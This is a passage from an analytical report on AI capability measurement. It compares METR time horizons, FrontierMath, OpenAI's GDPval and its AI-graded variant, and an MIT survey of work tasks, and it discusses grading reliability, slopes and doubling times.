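METR returned to the problem on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continued, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can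 finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures come from press accounts and so deserve some caution, but they fit the earlier measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Reaching 40 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, takes 5.3 doublings in a little over 18 months, or one about every three and a half months. The software horizon has therefore grown slightly faster than the four-month rate, and computer use has probably grown slightly slower. If the horizons are about 40 hours for software and 21 minutes for computer use, the software horizon is now more than 100 times longer, compared with 40 to 100 times in 2025. Given the errors in both numbers, the safest reading is that computer use has not caught up.

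### Cyber security and mathematics

METR's suite includes cyber security tasks, so its software trend partly covers this domain. The people timed on those tasks had less experience than those timed on the software tasks, which may slightly inflate the cyber time horizons.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks cyber security separately, using time horizons at 80% success. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, it found that the newest models were above the earlier trend on its own cyber tasks. It also estimated that METR's 80% horizon for software was doubling every 4.2 months, so cyber security shows no sign of lagging behind software. The stricter threshold is useful here because models take longer to reach the end of the task suite.

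In little over a year, AI went from solving few of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, to solving nearly all of them. When METR published its comparison in July 2025, it listed FrontierMath as a possible addition because it had "a much higher ceiling" than similar benchmarks. Tier 4, the hardest part, launched that month, and the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

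The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors could have lowered earlier scores, since a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, but they can't account for most of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

In log-odds, that rise is about 6.6 units in 14 months. With METR's usual slope, it would equal 11 doublings of the time horizon, or one about every five to six weeks, much faster than the three-month doubling time METR found for contest mathematics. But the slope comes from software tasks, and nobody has established that it applies to research-level mathematics. Systems can also solve a small number of similar problems in quick succession once they pass a certain level, so a jump in the score can exaggerate the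 change in ability.

The same AI model no longer leads in both mathematics and software. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index and also calculates separate versions for the two domains. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, 2026) reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the general index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If that also held for the software index, Fable's lead would equal a little over half a doubling, or about two months of progress.

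### Software and research work inside OpenAI and Google

All of these results come from benchmarks, but OpenAI's internal figures provide a check on the software result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' actual tasks without help. Between March and October, that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

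These two bands are one doubling apart, which is just enough to fit a logistic curve for each month. The estimated 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. This is slightly slower than METR's benchmark trend.

The levels still differ by a factor of about 18, with 2.2 hours in one case and a 40-hour week in the other. Much of that difference could come from whose hours are counted, since OpenAI's researchers presumably know their projects far better than METR's participants know its tasks. The 5- to 18-fold gap between outside contractors and maintainers could account for anywhere from less than a third of the difference to nearly all of it.

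Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the 80% horizon, which he puts at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark trend are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates imply.

The curves through OpenAI's two bands also show that the agents got much better at long tasks, while their reliability on short ones hardly changed. The curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The two horizons grew at different rates because the slope fell from 0.69 per doubling to 0.46.

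This calculation should be treated with caution because it extrapolates from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 13 minutes and would not have grown. The match with Naam's figure is also partly luck, since he adjusted his upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. But both approaches show that measured progress depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On these estimates, agents are rapidly becoming more likely to complete half a day's work, but have improved very little at doing small jobs reliably enough to go unchecked.

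AI performance depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR found a similar split in its own suite. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Performance evidently varies widely within software, so any single figure for the gap between software and another field is somewhat arbitrary.

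### Which tests still have room

FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer separate the best systems, and the original OSWorld's tasks are too short to measure horizons beyond a few minutes well. OSWorld 2.0 should remain useful for longer. If horizons double every four to five months from Qwen-CUA-Max's roughly 21 minutes, later systems would complete half of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in full around mid-2027, so the benchmark can still show whether computer use is catching up.

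METR's suite has some headroom again, but perhaps not for long. At the current rate, the horizon would grow from a work week to a work month in about eight months. Timing people on month-long tasks would be extremely expensive, and METR already relied mostly on estimates for eight-hour tasks. The reported software trend could therefore continue while the human task times it is based on become steadily less reliable.

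Driving improved the most slowly of the domains in the 2025 comparison, and METR's tracker does not cover it. If Tesla's horizon kept doubling every 20 months, it would have doubled once by November 2026, while the software horizon grew about 40-fold.

The November update also tested work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same account, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

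One explanation is that AI companies train their models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. This is harder to do when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. If this explanation is right, the domains with the best measurements are also the ones where AI improves fastest. It will be hard to test with tasks like evaluation design, where no system has produced anything useful, because the results show the current level of ability but not how fast it is improving. Progress may be easier to measure with the philosophical arguments, because the models' scores can be compared with people's and a later round could show whether the gap has narrowed.

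## GDPval: AI deliverables judged against professionals in 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations, in September 2025. It covers fields that METR's comparison barely touched, including nursing and general management. OpenAI named the test after gross domestic product (GDP) because it chose the occupations from the industries that contribute most to US GDP.

### How OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks

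Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Together, these sectors produce about three quarters of it. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Retail has only four, so the total is 44.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate and rental | 13.8% | Property managers, rental clerks, sales agents, brokers, concierges |
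| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers, administrative managers, social workers, police supervisors, recreation workers |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Production supervisors, purchasing agents, shipping and inventory clerks, industrial engineers, mechanical engineers |
| Professional services | 8.1% | Software developers, lawyers, accountants, IT managers, project managers |
| Health care | 7.6% | Registered nurses, nurse practitioners, health services managers, office supervisors, medical secretaries |
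| Finance | 7.4% | Financial managers, customer service representatives, securities sales agents, financial advisers, financial analysts |
| Retail | 6.3% | General managers, retail supervisors, pharmacists, private detectives |
| Wholesale | 5.8% | Sales managers, technical sales representatives, other sales representatives, sales supervisors, order clerks |
| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors, editors, journalists, audio and video technicians, film and video editors |

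The list includes some modestly paid jobs because total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much in the overall score as general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion.

The researchers had GPT-4o label each O*NET duty as either mainly physical or mainly digital or knowledge work, and kept occupations with at least 60% of their duties in the second group. This category is broad enough that registered nurses' work counts as 81% digital. For rental clerks, answering the telephone counts as digital but greeting customers does not. Each test task has to produce something a person can make on a computer, such as a nursing care plan, so the scores for nurses cover their paperwork but not their care of patients.

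Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. OpenAI required applicants to have at least four years in the occupation and accepted fewer than one in ten. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and each went through an average of five human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the first results come from this public subset.

Patwardhan and colleagues say a task takes an expert seven hours on average, which matches the 404 minutes in their cost analysis. But their appendix gives higher averages of 9.5 hours for the public subset and 8.6 for the full set. A few very long tasks pull these averages up, and half the public tasks take five hours or less. The times are the task writers' own estimates, which other professionals in the occupation checked.

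### One task, from request to ranking

In one public task, shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, the AI acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. New and prospective members can stay at the club while they buy or build a home, and the AI has to produce a PDF manual that takes the concierges through the steps for booking these stays. It receives one Word file with the steps and another with screenshots. The manual should carry the club's branding, be easy to follow and work both in print and on screen.

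The AI system returns a finished PDF without asking any questions. Experts in the same occupation then receive the request, both Word files and two unlabeled manuals, one made by the AI and one by the professional. They decide whether the AI's version is better, as good or worse, and explain why in writing. They have no fixed rule for weighing a skipped step against a badly cropped screenshot, so they rely on their sense of what a concierge team would need.

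For the first results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt. This gave each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. Grading took experts 109 minutes on average when they saw a task for the first time.

### The first results

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. In their October 2025 preprint, Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as "just over half" of the tasks, evidently by mistake. The wording is "just under half" in both the version they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and OpenAI's original announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025).

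The difference between 47.6% and 50% is small compared with the uncertainty. The margin of error would be about two percentage points if the nine comparisons on a task were independent, and almost seven if all nine always agreed. The real margin is somewhere in between.

OpenAI's own models scored lower but improved quickly. In the cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues list GPT-4o at 12.5%, o4-mini at 29.1%, o3 at 35.2% and GPT-5 at 39.0%. These appear to be win-or-tie rates, although the definition next to them mentions only wins. The researchers call the trend roughly linear, and it averages a little under two percentage points a month from GPT-4o in spring 2024 to GPT-5 in summer 2025. A few models from one company are weak evidence of future progress, and the trend can't stay linear indefinitely because the rate can't exceed 100%.

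The experts' written reasons explain some of the losses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often left out required files or content, while GPT-5 had more trouble with broken formatting than with facts. But the specific faults the researchers list apply to only about 18% of GPT-5's comparisons, and it lost about 61% of them. In most of its losses, the experts apparently just thought the professional's work was better.

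Many of the deliverables that lost to a professional's work were still usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losses were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic". In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the AI's version was better, which leaves about 48% for "acceptable but subpar". Adding the acceptable and better ones to GPT-5's wins and ties suggests that roughly 80% of its deliverables were usable.

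### Why a 50% win-or-tie rate is not parity

Patwardhan and colleagues draw the parity line at 50% on their poster, but because they count ties in the AI's favour, the line should be at 50% plus half the share of ties, or 55% if 10% of comparisons are ties. Having a second professional do every task, and judging that work in the same comparisons, would measure the parity line directly.

The choice of professionals works in the other direction. OpenAI selected its experts strictly, and they wrote the tasks as well as the human deliverables, so they knew exactly what each task called for. A typical member of the occupation might do worse against the same AI systems, so a system could match that person before it reached 50% against OpenAI's experts.

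Even at true parity, handing over the work would save less time than the score suggests, because somebody has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a simple routine in which an expert tries the AI once, reviews its work and redoes the task if the work isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times faster than a professional, who took 404 minutes. But a professional also needs 109 minutes to review the output and has a 61% chance of having to do the task anyway. Including both, the expected time is 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working alone. With GPT-4o, the same process takes longer than working without AI.

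Review time also limits the speedup from better models. At a win rate of 80%, the routine would be about twice as fast as a professional alone, and with a model that never lost, it would be only 3.6 times as fast. The researchers note that their estimates omit the time people spend reviewing each other's work, which makes AI look worse, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes it look better.

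### Differences between occupations, sectors and file types

Patwardhan and colleagues found that model performance differed widely between sectors. The strongest models came close to the 50% line in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model scored low in some other sectors. Results varied similarly between individual occupations.

These differences are much less certain than the overall score because each occupation has only five tasks in the public subset. If a model had a 50% chance on every task and the experts always agreed with each other, about 16 of the 44 occupations would still score 80% or higher, or 20% or lower, by chance. Sector scores are more reliable because each sector has 25 tasks (20 in retail), but their margin of error could still be around 20 percentage points. The nine comparisons per task help to average out the graders' opinions, but they don't measure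 how the model would do on other tasks in the same occupation. The public subset includes only 14% of the O*NET tasks that the researchers counted.

Win rates also varied widely by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1's win rate as 48% for PowerPoint files, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text. GPT-5 did better on plain text, at 22%. The low rates for plain text are surprising, since language models are built to produce text.

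The Decoder suggests, plausibly, that neat layout may sway graders even when the content is no better. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its formatting and correctness, and had it pick the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Black squares had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and the new instructions eliminated them. But the instructions also made GPT-5 check that it had delivered everything, so layout may not explain the whole gain. Plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations and may be harder for AI.

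Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily on longer ones, as they do in METR's software tests. Some of the differences between occupations could therefore come from task length.

### How far the graders agreed

Agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable averaged 71%. Each expert preferred the AI's work, preferred the professional's or called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues counted matching verdicts as full agreement, opposite preferences as zero, and a preference paired with a tie as half.

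Agreement of 71% is only moderately good, since two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is higher for weak models, whose work graders rarely prefer. If two graders each picked the AI's work at random 10% of the time and the professional's work otherwise, they would agree 82% of the time. This may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, although the researchers also say those models' work was easier to tell from a professional's.

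Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, so disagreement does not necessarily make the overall score wrong. But it tends to pull scores towards 50%, which makes the gap look smaller than it is, both when AI is behind, as it was in 2025, and once it is ahead. Some of the disagreement may also be a matter of taste, with no correct verdict.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader is based on GPT-5, and researchers have found that models often favour their own output. It agreed less with the experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI does not consider the grader a replacement for experts.

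The human comparisons weren't perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but didn't change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. An expert who recognised AI work might have rated it lower or higher as a result, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results because it was testing its own products, though it is somewhat reassuring that a competitor's model came first. The bigger concern is that a company that designs a test can also train its models for that kind of work. OpenAI reports that it gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and it did. This was a reasonable experiment, and the training may have taught the model useful skills, but such training could make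 GDPval scores rise faster than performance on work that models haven't been trained for.

### What changes when the instructions are incomplete

The golf club manual task gave the AI a precise request and exactly the two files it needed. This was typical, as graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. Real requests are often vaguer. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach.

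Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this problem by cutting details from the requests, such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. The shortened requests averaged 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse on these and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the main results.

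The experiment shows that complete instructions help GPT-5, but professionals would probably also do worse with less information. In a real job they could ask a colleague, which GDPval doesn't allow. The AI also gets only one attempt and no feedback, so the test doesn't cover revision, which improves much professional work.

GDPval also excludes work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. This probably affects some occupations much more than others. An editor's main product is a document, but a social worker's reports are a by-product of meetings with families, so equal scores would not mean that AI was equally close to doing both jobs. Other researchers have since built tests in which the agent must gather its own context.

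### Scores for later models

OpenAI soon claimed that GPT-5.2 could outperform professionals on GDPval's well-specified tasks at more than 11 times their speed, according to Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'*. GPT-5 had been 90 times faster than professionals. If OpenAI measured both speeds the same way, GPT-5.2 may have spent up to eight times as long as GPT-5 on each task, and some of its improvement could come from the extra time.

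At ICLR 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the top model won or tied about 74% of the time. According to their poster, experts graded the public subset through blind comparisons.

Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said in June 2026 that the newest models matched or beat people in about 80% of cases. He described the grader as "human or automatic", according to the Portuguese news site ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026), so it is less clear who did the grading here. He stressed that the figure applied to selected office tasks, not whole occupations.

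Taken at face value, the increase from 39% to 80% is much faster than the earlier trend, which would have reached 55% to 60% by June 2026. A score of 80% is also above the parity line for any plausible share of ties, since the line would be that high only if 60% of comparisons ended in a tie. The main doubts are whether automated grading inflated the result and how much of the gain would carry over to tasks with less precise instructions.

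OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) grouped GDPval tasks by business department and found that GPT-5.6 was better than GPT-5.5 overall, but that the improvement varied between kinds of work. Departments with larger gains tended to increase their use of the strongest models more, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. This is only weak evidence that GDPval measures something users notice, because a correlation of that size across so few departments could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in usage growth.

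OpenAI has since moved on to GDPval v2, an internal test based on longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch to 17 November and repeats these gains, but does not give absolute scores or say who did the grading.

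Without absolute scores, readers can't tell from the gains how close the model is to expert level. A rise of 6.2 points could take a model from 50% to 56.2% or from 90% to 96.2%. OpenAI also says it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to make better-designed slides, spreadsheets and documents. Better design is useful to customers, but it is also the quality most likely to sway a grader comparing two files.

### GDPval-AA, the version graded by AI models

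Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. It uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks, but AI models do the grading. The similar names make its scores easy to confuse with OpenAI's.

In GDPval-AA, models work in the same scaffold, which lets them search the web and run programs. Judges see two anonymous deliverables for the same task, usually from competing models, and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis converts these choices into Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other.

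Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version of GDPval-AA. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis replaced it in June 2026 with a rotating panel of three models and reset the scale so that professionals' work sits at about 1,000 points. Claude Fable 5 then led with 1,818, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,638 and GPT-5.5 at 1,531. Artificial Analysis also publishes ratings on the old scale, where Opus 4.8 has about 1,890 points, so ratings can only be compared within the same scale. GDPval-AA v2 is unrelated to OpenAI's GDPval v2, which uses different tasks.

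Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 531 points means GPT-5.5 should beat a professional about 95% of the time. Chatterji's figure of about 80% dates from the same month, when GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest release, and it includes ties. An 80% success rate corresponds to a lead of only about 240 points. The ratings from model judges therefore seem to put AI much further ahead of professionals than OpenAI's own evaluation does.

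Some of this gap could come from different scaffolds or from the Elo method, which estimates a model's lead over professionals partly from its results against other models. Automated judges may also prefer AI work, and they overrated new models on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval-AA is useful for ranking models under the same conditions, but OpenAI's human-graded comparisons are better evidence of how close AI is to professional performance.

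## The MIT survey of more than 6,000 work tasks

GDPval's public subset has only five tasks per occupation, too few to show reliably which occupations AI is closest to mastering. Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, studied more tasks in less depth. They collected 60,845 ratings of AI answers to short written assignments covering 6,648 O*NET tasks from nearly the whole US labour market. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company paid for the research.

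Mertens and colleagues released preliminary results in spring 2026, based on 17,205 ratings, and a revised version dated 21 July. Both versions test the same 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, so newer AI cannot explain any difference between the two versions. The figures below come from the July version unless stated otherwise.

### From a job duty to a rated answer

O*NET lists 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a text-only language model would cut a worker's time by more than 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six short scenarios for each task and checked that each scenario represented a meaningful part of the task, needed only text as output and contained all the necessary information. This left 11,536 tasks. The survey has so far covered 58% of them, mostly with two scenarios each.

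One of the tasks is preparing restaurant bills. In the scenario, the till has broken down, and the AI has to split a table's order into three bills with different taxes on food and alcohol. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each should include $3 for it. Mertens and colleagues print two answers, and the weaker one puts $6 on each bill, charging for the dish twice.

The raters came from Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and needed at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, then rated five models' answers without being told that AI had written them. The raters' median estimate of how long the task would take a person was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the estimates were 25 hours or more.

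Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9. A score of 4 to 6 means the answer is useful with edits, 7 is the pass mark, and 9 means the answer is better than an average worker's. The raters did not see a professional's answer to the same scenario, so they had to compare the AI's work with what they imagined a manager would accept.

The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks, repetitive ratings and implausible time estimates. This strict screening makes the final data more trustworthy, but the amount discarded also shows how unreliable paid online ratings can be. Raters also needed far less experience than the four years GDPval required. One person normally rated all the answers to a scenario, so the survey gives little indication of how often two workers would agree.

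### Success rates by quality and job family

Raters judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. They rated 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better. These averages include small and old models such as Meta's Llama 2, so they understate what the best systems could do. The best models available at the time succeeded on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

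The table shows results by job family, O*NET's term for a broad group of occupations. Slopes are per tenfold increase in task duration, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically different from zero.

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Average task (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 | +0.07 |
| Life, physical and social science | 3,750 | 54.8% | 16.3 | −0.24* |
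| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.34* |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 13.7 | −0.18* |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29* |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28* |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 3,955 | 57.4% | 14.1 | −0.18* |
| Education and library | 6,050 | 61.0% | 7.5 | −0.15* |
| Community and social service | 2,015 | 61.5% | 11.2 | −0.24* |
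| Sales | 2,965 | 62.6% | 4.8 | −0.18* |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14* |
| Food preparation and serving | 1,275 | 64.8% | 2.4 | −0.01 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 |
| Protective service | 925 | 64.9% | 5.8 | −0.15 |
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39* |
| Transportation and material moving | 1,110 | 66.0% | 1.4 | −0.10 |
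| Building and grounds cleaning | 355 | 66.8% | 6.6 | +0.07 |
| Production | 1,425 | 67.9% | 3.3 | −0.03 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% | 4.5 | +0.21 |
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% | 1.3 | +0.05 |
| Construction and extraction | 665 | 68.4% | 12.1 | −0.04 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 | +0.06 |

The gap between the top and bottom job families is only 19 percentage points, smaller than in most other tests. Some of the differences reflect task length. Engineering tasks take about 16 times as long as healthcare support tasks. If scores change with task length at the rate seen across the whole survey, that would account for about 8 of the 13 points between the two families.

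The high score for installation, maintenance and repair (69%) covers the written work that surrounds repairs. The survey leaves out a mechanic's main job, because its screening instructions give hands-on equipment repair as an example of work that a language model barely speeds up.

These job-family figures are levels averaged over all 41 models, so they don't show which family is improving faster. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, nevertheless takes the spread between them as a sign that AI is advancing at different rates across occupations. Murray also gives the figure for installation and repair as more than 70%, which is consistent with the preliminary version's 72.5%, based on only 120 ratings.

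The slopes for the smaller families are equally unstable. The slope for legal work is +0.07, plus or minus about 0.4, so the true slope could be as steep as in management. The slope for personal care changed from −0.93 in the preliminary version to −0.39 in the July version.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Across all the data, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when a task takes ten times as long. Starting from a 60% success rate, that is a drop of between six and seven percentage points. The next table compares this slope with two steeper ones, which come up again in the dispute with METR. All three curves have the same success rate on the survey's median task:

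| Task duration | Slope −0.27 per tenfold | Slope −1.08 per tenfold | Slope −2.0 per tenfold (0.6 per doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 89% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 71% | 79% |
| 2.75 hours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 48% | 38% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 30% | 13% |

The steep curve in the right-hand column would produce "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly succeeds on a narrow band of tasks. The flat curve in the left-hand column would produce a "rising tide", in which AI improves by similar amounts on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress in their data is almost entirely a rising tide.

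How suddenly AI changes a worker's job depends on how fast the log-odds of success rise on the tasks in that job, not on the slope alone. For frontier models in the survey, the log-odds rose by 0.411 a year. At that pace, the success rate on any given task would take nearly 11 years to go from 10% to 90%, whatever the slope. On a steep slope, each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds, compared with 0.09 on the survey's curve for frontier models, so change is sudden when horizons also grow quickly.

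The flat slope means that AI improves at short and long tasks almost together. On the frontier curve, AI reaches a given success rate on tasks that take ten times as long only nine months later. Gradual improvement therefore gives each worker plenty of warning, but it may not leave much time between the automation of small and large tasks.

### Gains from newer and larger models

Models released in 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by nearly the same amount at every task duration. On the fitted curves, the gain is about eight percentage points for five-minute tasks and nine for 40-hour tasks. The slopes of the two curves are almost identical, at −0.28 and −0.27.

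Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, beat smaller ones by about ten points on five-minute tasks but by less than six on 40-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training in how to combine the parts of a long task. Larger models still do better after allowing for release date.

The study's most direct evidence on rates of improvement is an appendix chart that compares older and newer models within each job family. It uses only tasks that both an older and a newer model attempted, so a change in the mix of tasks can't create an apparent gain. Performance improved by a similar amount in all but a few families. The researchers suggest that differences in task structure may explain why the gains varied even between families with similar task lengths.

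This suggests that AI can improve at similar rates in fields as different as management and education. The evidence is much weaker for small families. Legal work has 600 ratings, and if about 40% of them were for older models, the margin of error on AI's improvement would be about eight points, as large as the typical gain. For management, with 6,510 ratings, the margin would be about two and a half points. The comparison can rule out large differences between the big families, but AI could have improved at legal work twice as fast as average, or not at all, without the ratings showing a clear difference.

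It also covers only two broad generations of models, each including both weak and strong ones, so a large improvement in a field might not show up if only the best models made it.

### Why the 2.7-month doubling time misleads

Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task that frontier models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This sounds even faster than METR's results for software. But it comes from dividing the slope by the yearly gain in log-odds:

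doubling time = 0.301 × slope ÷ yearly gain = 0.301 × 0.308 ÷ 0.411 = 0.226 years

Here 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, and 0.308 is the slope for frontier models, without its minus sign. Halving the slope would halve the doubling time even if the models improved no faster.

The study's estimated doubling time fell from 3.8 months in the preliminary version to 2.7 in the July version, although the models were the same. About a third of the fall comes from a higher estimate of the yearly gain, which rose from 0.369 to 0.411, and the rest from a flatter slope, which fell from 0.387 to 0.308.

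A change in the order in which raters saw the answers may explain some of that flattening. The order was fixed for the early ratings and random for those collected from February 2026. In the full data, the slope is −0.36 with a fixed order and −0.24 with a random order, and nearly all the ratings added for the July version used a random order.

Time horizons are even less stable. For a frontier model released in August 2025, the preliminary equation gives a 50% horizon of about 240 hours, while the July equation gives about 1,300 hours, more than half a working year. The predicted success rate on a task of median length rose only from 68% to just under 70%. In the July version, the same model's horizon would be a little over two hours at 70% success and less than three minutes at 80%. The survey's overall slope is only 0.08 per doubling, below the minimum of 0.25 that METR set for its comparison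 of benchmarks.

Success rates, the researchers' preferred measure, rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. These figures are much less sensitive to the slope.

Whether progress looks faster at stricter standards depends on the measure. Mertens and colleagues write that it is "even faster" there, and the doubling time falls to 2.4 months for average-worker quality and 1.6 months for superior quality. But failures take longer to halve at stricter standards, between 2.3 and 3.1 years for average quality and between 3.2 and 4.5 years for superior quality. The time failures take to halve is more relevant to an employer who wants excellent work.

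### The dispute with METR over the slope

Mertens and colleagues reanalysed Kwa and colleagues' software data and found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own. They don't state the unit, but they compare the slope directly with −0.27 in a simulation, which implies that it is also per tenfold increase in duration. It would then equal about 0.33 per doubling, about half of METR's average slope of 0.6.

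Pooling could explain the difference. METR's figure averages slopes fitted to each system separately, and a single curve fitted to weak and strong systems together is flatter. Suppose half of all attempts come from a system with a one-minute horizon and half from one with a 100-minute horizon, each with a slope of −2.0 per tenfold increase in task length. Their combined success rate is 74% on one-minute tasks and 26% on 100-minute tasks, a slope of only about −1.05. The range in METR's data is even wider, because a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about a thousandfold in six years. If the reanalysis fitted one curve to all the systems, a slope near −1.08 would not be surprising.

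The unit could also be the natural logarithm, as in METR's formula. The slope would then be about −2.5 per tenfold increase. With either unit, the curve for a typical single system is at least six times as steep in METR's data as in the survey, so Mertens and colleagues have probably understated the disagreement.

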